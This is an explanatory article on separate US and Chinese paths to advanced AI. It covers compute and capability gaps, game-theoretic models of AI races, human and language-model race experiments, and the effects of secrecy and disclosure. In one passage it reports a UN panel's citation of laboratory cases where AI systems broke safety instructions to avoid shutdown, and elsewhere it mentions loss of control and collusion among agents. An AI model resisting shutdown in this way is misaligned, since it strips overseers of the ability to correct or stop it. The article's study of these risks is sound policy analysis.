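# Separate national paths to advanced AI, and international agreements proposed to prevent fragmentation

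## Who is building advanced AI, and how national efforts differ

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They answer to different governments, have very different supplies of computer chips, and see only part of how the other side trains and tests its models. One worry is that this arrangement leads each side to neglect safety and produces powerful systems with conflicting goals. Diplomats and researchers have proposed remedies ranging from warning channels between governments to binding treaties and joint laboratories. Critics reply that several independent efforts are healthier than one, or that the world is safer if a particular country stays ahead.

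### Basic terms

Developers build modern AI systems by training a large model on text, images and code rather than writing rules for its behaviour. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are useful. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model loses that status within months as newer ones replace it. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, but outsiders usually lack the training data needed to rebuild it.

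Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Researchers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs, or measure stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can do, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. (Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general, which invites confusion.)

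Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Developers can reward a model for good behaviour during training, but they cannot reliably tell from its weights what it will pursue in a new situation. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts, found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and cited laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A government therefore cannot be sure of the goals of its own country's systems, let alone a rival's.

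### Three senses of fragmentation

People who call AI "fragmented" may mean that different countries build the systems, that the systems have different goals, or that they follow different rules.

Fragmentation is easiest to see in the development of AI. OpenAI in San Francisco released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Z.ai in Beijing released GLM-5.2 six months later, in June 2026. The two models have similar overall abilities, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the American AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

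The same assessment contains a modest example of fragmentation of goals. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions at a much higher rate than the American models CAISI tested, but at a lower rate than other Chinese models. The developers had evidently trained their models with different limits on what to answer. This difference in behaviour may reflect how much effort each company put into safeguards more than any deeper difference in what the systems pursue.

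A company that offers the same model in the European Union and the United States also faces different rules. In the EU, transparency duties under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models and ruled out compulsory licensing.

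These separations need not occur together. Two states could develop AI separately and still train their systems towards similar goals, or share a set of rules while each protected its own laboratories. Development itself is also only partly separate. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data Chinese developers use for training.

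### How capability is distributed

The United Nations panel estimated that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. The estimate excludes clusters that states or companies keep hidden. In the same year, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models, so even in what are called national efforts, companies make most of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. No country has the whole supply chain for advanced chips. ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and Nvidia in the United States each hold 80% or more of the world market for their step in making them.

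Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, appears to have about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, is the source of the Horinger estimate. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat those units could rem, and from that estimated how much electricity the computers inside could draw. They combined the result with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and estimated that about 105,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation. A 910C does about 0.76 of the work of an H100, so the total is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that interval is only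 around an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

The shortage originates in chipmaking, where American export controls constrain Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number produced and estimated that Huawei's total compute output was roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

Measured by what the models can do, the distance is much shorter. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

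p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted these numbers to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, plotted each country's best models against their release dates, and compared the two curves. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model had roughly fourteen times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task.

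DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference from CAISI's longer estimate comes from the choice of tests. On one high-school mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's estimate has the advantage that it chose its tests before seeing results and that developers cannot train on unpublished questions. But CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two rivals, and outsiders cannot rerun its unpublished tests.

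Newer measurements mostly fall between these figures:

- Going by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in overall ability in the summer of 2026, and about four months behind in cyber skills, where CAISI found it level with a model that Anthropic had released in February.
- Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to fourteen.
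- Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported. That measures which answers people prefer.
- UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking skills only. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models.

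Some sources express the gap as a percentage. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cited Stanford University's AI Index in reporting that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months, because a few points on a test where every leading model scores close to the maximum can represent half a year of work. The same two models may be far apart on a harder test. All of the model comparisons also leave out systems that companies have built but not released.

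China has a fifth of America's compute but remains within a year of it in AI. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes this to copying. Efficient engineering is another possible explanation, since V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks in CAISI's tests. If China depends on copying, it should keep lagging as long as there is something newer to copy, and would rarely take the lead. But a developer that gets more out of each chip could overtake its American competitors.

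### What states say they want

The United States presents AI as something to build and adopt quickly. Tanner and colleagues summarise the June 2026 order as allowing developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. A national security memorandum three days later listed adoption first among its four pillars and directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The United States also signed a statement with 34 other countries in favour of a pro-growth approach, and its representative at the United Nations in July spoke of economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment". In these documents, safety largely means security, specifically the protection of networks and supply chains.

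China's official statements on AI emphasize development and cooperation. In July 2026 its planning commission issued an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance, and 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing had proposed. Observers disagree about China's underlying aim. The Brookings analyst Kyle Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to put AI to use. Chatham House, a British research institute, holds that the promise of AGI or superintelligence is the key goal of the competition between the two powers. The House committee regards the free release of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. The disagreement matters because a government that mainly wants better factories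 and hospitals gains less from reaching AGI first. Even if China does have that preference, it may not be permanent, since Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different direction of Chinese developers partly to constraints on their industry that can ease.

The European Union wants trustworthy AI governed by law and, increasingly, an AI industry of its own. It has few frontier developers, so most of the models it regulates are built elsewhere. Tanner and colleagues report that its representative at the July meeting in Geneva called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. That same summer, the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Chatham House sees a general shift in the EU from safety towards competitiveness, driven by industry pressure and fear of an American backlash.

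States without frontier developers mainly ask for access to AI and the means to use it. Many have no published strategy. The United Nations panel notes that less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first; most other groups put safety first. Countries that depend on foreign models can lose access to them. At a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026, a reporter pointed out that the US government had withdrawn two of Anthropic's newest models and had restored them only the night before. A country that runs its hospitals or banks on such a model has no say in that decision. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the producer cannot revoke them, which partly explains their appeal.

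### The worry as a chain of claims

The fear that separate national paths lead to disaster combines several claims, and evidence can count for or against each of them.

1. States develop advanced AI apart from one another and keep their work secret.
2. Rivalry makes each of them take less care over safety than it otherwise would.
3. The systems they build acquire different goals.
4. Systems with different goals clash, and people suffer serious harm.
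5. International agreements could break the chain.

Chatham House argues that competition "rewards secrecy and speed", that companies resist costly safety provisions, and that neither Washington nor Beijing can accept enforceable limits at present. It is therefore pessimistic about international agreements and expects that a durable system may emerge only after a crisis. By contrast, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the July UN briefing not to wait, because the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say they and their peoples will have in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, added that the response has to be international because cyberattacks and other misuses of AI cross borders.

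The secrecy is only partial. Cottier and Bye had to count cooling towers because Huawei does not publish the information they needed. Yet CAISI could download DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and run them on its own servers, which no Chinese institute can do with the leading American models. The training process, the safety work and whatever the companies have not released remain hidden on both sides.

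There is little evidence so far about how the goals of different countries' AI systems compare. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The UN panel is concerned instead that systems trained on the same consolidated data may all reflect the same dominant languages and perspectives. Copying between models would also make them more alike. People worried about this have a reason to want more independent efforts. The panel also lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the new risks that arise when many AI agents interact, but it does not tie these risks to nationality, and they could also arise between two agents from the same company.

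The claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If each of the first four had a hypothetical 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only about 24%. But the danger does not depend on every claim being true. A careless developer could lose control of a system even without a foreign rival, and hostile governments could do enormous damage by directing two perfectly aligned systems at each other.

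People who believe countries are competing to build advanced AI can still disagree about how to respond. Chatham House notes that political leaders answer calls for a slowdown by pointing to the race. They argue that if the winner gains an advantage nobody can match, losing is the greater danger. On that view, a country should respond to a dangerous rival by extending its lead, and an agreement to slow both sides would be worth signing only if it preserved that lead.

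## How competition between states can reduce care over safety

Testing a model for longer, or holding it back to investigate an odd result, delays its release. If a rival is close behind, the developer may lose its lead, so states in an AI race have a reason to take less care than each would take alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. Racing shortens the time left for alignment research, draws money and staff away from it, and makes it harder for the two sides to work on it together. Developers may also loosen the restraints on their systems to gain speed. Even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them then decides the outcome for everyone.

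Whether a state should give in to this pressure depends on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, describes when a state is better off racing.

### Prisoner's dilemma and trust dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two equal countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, so the winner's advantage is A − B. Countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of being first, while a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of accident,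 misuse or war.

Suppose that A = 10, B = 2, x = ¼ and c = 1. The countries then expect these payoffs, with country 1's listed first:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1: accelerate | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each country scores higher by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival keeps to the baseline pace, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both kept to the baseline pace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it.

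Now raise the shared cost to c = 3:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1: accelerate | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country now does better to keep to the baseline if its rival does, but it still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or coordination game. Each side prefers joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable because neither country can improve its position by changing course alone.

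The game becomes a trust dilemma when c exceeds (½ − x)(A − B), the gain a country expects in the race from accelerating alone, which is 2 in this example. Even then, a country that distrusts its rival may still race. With c = 3, holding back is the better choice only if the country thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above two thirds. With c = 20, a chance above one in ten would be enough.

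Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They direct the argument at people who want the United States to race because superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They reply that if this is true and governments know it, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who commanded it could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that weighed these dangers would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and joint racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the last two numbers, but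 their text requires this version.) A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so restraint could make sense even if checks on the rival were far from perfect.

Another example in the same paper shows how fear of a rival can still lead a state to build superintelligence. In it, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one. It also expects a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. The United States would therefore build, and an agreement would have to bring the 20% below 10% before restraint made sense. It is also unclear whose losses count, because Katzke and Futerman treat the concentration of power inside a country as a danger to the state, but the leaders who would hold that power might see it as a benefit.

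A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, contains a simpler calculation. If both sides pause, nothing happens. If one builds, it loses control with probability p. Pausing alongside a pausing rival is then the better choice when

p > W / (W + D),

where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough. If the two are equal in size, the risk must exceed 50%. One reader objected that leaders might value winning very highly, since superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. That would raise the threshold.

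This formula leaves out the harm from coming second because nobody comes second if both states pause. That harm does matter in Abraham and colleagues' model, where one country builds AGI even when both show restraint. The dispute over which game states are playing is therefore partly about whether restraint means building nothing or building slowly. If states agree to build nothing, they need not fear losing for as long as the agreement holds, but if they agree to build slowly, one of them will still lose.

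Abraham and colleagues also extend their model over time. Each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, earning income from ordinary AI in every round before then. In the first table above, restraint becomes stable if the baseline pace earns enough extra income per round. That extra income must exceed 0.11 if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, and 1 if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems nearer, and it cannot become stable in this way if faster development also earns more in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND study, extends another set of race models to include accumulating risks and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

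### How large the danger must be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before a self-interested state preferred to pause. They build on a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but allow a disaster to outweigh the prize. Their model has five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. It is zero when the two are level.
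- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where coming second costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states. Its unit is the value of a safe win, so C = 3 means a disaster three times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead counts. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory.
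- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a pausing rival improves a state's odds of winning by a factor of e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Pausing against a racing rival worsens them by the same factor. The expected payoff for state *i* against state *j* is

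EUᵢ = Pr(*i* wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + Pr(*i* loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

If two states are level (Δ = 0) in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1, then B = 1.5, and a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. When the rival pauses, pausing too is worth 0.5, an even chance of a safe win, while racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Racing is therefore worth 0.57 at C = 1 and 0.33 at C = 3, and it is the better choice only when C is below about 1.59.

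If the rival races, pausing makes sense only when the danger is much greater, above about C = 8.86. A state that pauses still suffers if the racing rival wins and loses control, so pausing alone protects it only slightly.

| Cost of losing control | Rival pauses: payoff from pausing / racing | Rival races: payoff from pausing / racing | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.06 / 0.28 | Both race |
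| C = 3 | 0.50 / 0.33 | −0.19 / −0.03 | Both pause or both race |
| C = 10 | 0.50 / −0.53 | −1.04 / −1.08 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A fourth, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. With a gap of 0.2, for example, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C stays at 3, this lead is large enough that the frontrunner does best to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard does best to race, because racing against a pausing frontrunner raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

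The two thresholds depend considerably on the other inputs. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers them from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling σ lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

Some of the model's assumptions predetermine its results. The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge are very uncertain. With a 5% risk, the first threshold nearly doubles to 2.93. The second falls to 5.16, because in this model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. The model also assumes that pausing carries no risk. But one state still wins the race even when both pause, so what the paper calls a moratorium is, in the formulas, perfectly safe development. Although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the two states' chances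 of winning always add up to 100%, which means one of them always builds it.

The most important assumption is that both governments see the same danger. Suppose two level states disagree, with one putting C at 1 and the other at 3. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would pause if its rival paused, but it does better to race if its rival races. One government that takes the danger lightly is therefore enough to make both race. Roussel and colleagues expect that more than two competitors would further reduce the room for a pause. They also note that real governments face elections and may prefer short-term gains to the interests of the whole country.

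Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and that a stable pause may therefore be closer than people commonly assume. Their evidence includes open letters from scientists, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that governments' estimates of C are near the thresholds. The June 2026 order against compulsory licensing suggests that the current US administration's estimate is not.

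### When the race is already under way

In the models so far, a greater danger eventually persuades states to hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this stops being true near the end of a race. Two states have AGI almost ready, and the first to deploy it ends the game. The leader's payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

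V is the value of AGI, S is the share that goes to the follower, π is the chance that the system is safe, D is the loss from a disaster and I is the cost of deployment. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following.

With an 80% chance of safety, V = 20, D = 100, I = 10 and nothing for the follower, leading is worth −14 and following −20, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. If the disaster is ten times worse, the figures become −194 and −200, and leading is still better by 6. Tan calls the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. With the worse disaster its upper end rises to 262.5, so states deploy against their own interests in more cases when the danger is greater.

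Distrust gives states another reason to deploy first. If a state believes that its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first seems less risky to it than letting the rival do so, and this difference matters more the worse the disaster would be. With the original numbers, the state would deploy an AGI of any positive value. The people most afraid of a catastrophe can therefore have the strongest motive to hurry, if they trust themselves more than the other side. Some arguments for national leadership in AI rest on the belief that one's own side is more likely to build a safe system.

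Tan's result depends on the options he gives the two states. Each can lead or follow, but they cannot both refrain from deploying. If neither deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −14. Tan compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The follower in his AGI model cannot make itself safe by holding back, because he assumes that the leader will deploy anyway. He says that his model describes the final stage, while Abraham and colleagues' model describes the choice before the race begins. If he is right about the final stage, states have to establish trust before they reach it. But his model assumes that a rival would deploy regardless, which is the main question.

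### People in an experimental race

While these models predict what rational states would do, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people actually behave. Participants recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units rather than 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe.

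Each race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected less Unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later. The rules may explain why the higher maximum did not reduce Unsafe play. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move would win the whole prize at a risk of only 10%, even under the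 90% maximum. On average that would be worth about 99 units, against 59 for playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize. A single Unsafe move would also be worth more than playing Safe throughout in the two groups with lower maximum risks.

Imitation was the clearest of the other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. People who started with an Unsafe move were also more likely to play Unsafe later.

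The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of a player choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, a larger lead was instead associated with higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

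The researchers also compared the results with a simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population by imitation. At its standard settings, the simulation predicts about 98% Unsafe play at a 60% maximum risk and 2% at 90%, but the participants behaved much the same in both groups. The simulation came closest to the data when the researchers made imitation depend only weakly on success and added a lot of random change.

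### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported how often language models played Unsafe in this game. Over the first five rounds, the human participants had played Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano played it 54% of the time, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

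The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the distance between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the risk level. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when in last place, which is consistent with a fear of falling behind. When the prompt told it to play a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when in last place (50%).

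The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it could reconstruct the current state of a race in only 37% of cases, and it calculated expected payoffs correctly in only 17%. Its choices also changed when the researchers described the same game differently. They audited only this model in such detail, so the results for the other seven may reflect strategy, confusion or the wording of the prompt. Those results are better evidence of how much language models vary than of how a race affects its competitors.

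### From participants to governments

Paid participants are a limited stand-in for governments. They risked small sums in a game that lasted a few minutes, and they could not negotiate, inspect each other or sign an agreement. But after every round they saw their opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk, which is far more than the US and Chinese governments know about each other's laboratories.

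The harm in the experiment was also private, since a reckless winner lost only its own earnings. In a trust dilemma, the main reason to hold back is that everyone would share the disaster. The experiment therefore does not test the central claim of Katzke and Futerman or of Roussel and colleagues. It also cannot show how much competition reduces care, because every participant had a rival. The imitation may carry over to governments, since earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas also found that people tend to reciprocate. A government that saw its rival dropping safeguards might do the same, though it would have advisers, laws and voters to consider first.

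The conduct of governments gives some support to this worry. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration invokes the race when it argues against regulating AI, and that the president has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But officials who oppose regulation for other reasons would also have reason to invoke the race, so such statements do not prove that competition caused the policy. Tan cites OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband a team working on how to control superintelligence. If competition was behind that decision, much of it came from other American companies.

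Other evidence suggests that the two states are not yet racing as hard as the models assume. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed that coming second would be fatal. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They trace much of the talk of a race to American sources, including technology companies that gain from it. This talk could still give China a reason to start racing if its leaders believe it, since in a trust dilemma a state races because it expects its rival to race.

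## What secrecy between rivals does, and when disclosure backfires

A state in a trust dilemma acts on what it believes about its rival, so a mistaken belief can be enough to start a race. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

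This suggests that rivals should tell each other more, but the effect depends on what they tell. A state could disclose four things about its AI:

- Capabilities: what its systems can do and how fast they are improving.
- Safety methods: how it trains, restrains and monitors them.
- Test results: what evaluations found, such as an ability to break into computer networks.
- Incidents: what went wrong in development or use.

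One announcement can reveal several of these at once. Publishing a test showing that a model can break into corporate networks warns the companies, but also lets rivals see how good the model is.

### The case against secrecy

Rendall and colleagues argue that ignorance about the balance of power could lead to war. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, and tests of that capability are often inaccurate, so two governments could each believe they would win a fight. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

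Secrecy about AI failures leaves ministries little chance to learn from each other's mistakes. Governments hide how they use AI in diplomacy and intelligence, and suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons not to publish failures. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) warns that ministries in allied countries may depend on the same suppliers, so a single fault could affect many of them at once.

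States may also be unsure what a rival intends. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a game in which one state gains a decisive advantage from AI, and only that state knows whether it would use it to violate the other's sovereignty. The other state may attack first because it fears this outcome. None of the four kinds of disclosure would settle this doubt, and news that the first state was close to such an advantage could make an attack more likely.

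### When rivals know each other's position

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued that knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues later adapted the paper's model.

Each team in the model has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − E, where E stands for enmity. At E = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

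If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends only on enmity and on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

s = Δ / E if Δ is smaller than E, and s = 1 otherwise.

Suppose E = 0.5. A leader with a narrow lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With a wide lead of 0.4, it chooses 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it takes no risk.

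A team with a narrow lead cannot be more cautious without the second team overtaking it. If it chose a safety level of 0.5 with a lead of 0.1, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.25. When the leader's safety level is only 0.2, the second team would have to go below 0.1 to win, and winning would be worth no more to it than losing.

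Armstrong and colleagues compared this with a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and one in which teams do not know even that. For two teams with E = 0.5, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

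As μ increases, the winner depends more on differences in capability and less on cutting corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too, which becomes rare as μ grows. Teams that know both capabilities take risks when they are close together, which remains more common. Openness is therefore safer than private knowledge at μ = 1 and more dangerous at μ = 2, although at maximum enmity it is never safer. The paper's conclusion that more information increases the danger therefore does not hold in every case its formulas cover.

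Complete ignorance is safest because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind does not know whether cutting corners on safety would help it win. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to this state, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now compare their models on shared benchmarks, so that ignorance would be hard to restore.

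### How much luck there is in the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, using the same kind of formula as Roussel and colleagues. Their decisiveness parameter, *m*, is the inverse of σ in Roussel and colleagues' model, so a lead matters more when *m* is larger. A state that scores 0.1 higher than its rival has a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 2 and an 88% chance at *m* = 20.

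A state gains little by cutting corners when *m* is small, so both sides are careful. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above that. As luck comes to matter more, rivals who know they are close quickly become more careful, while a state that knows only that it is weak goes on cutting corners for longer.

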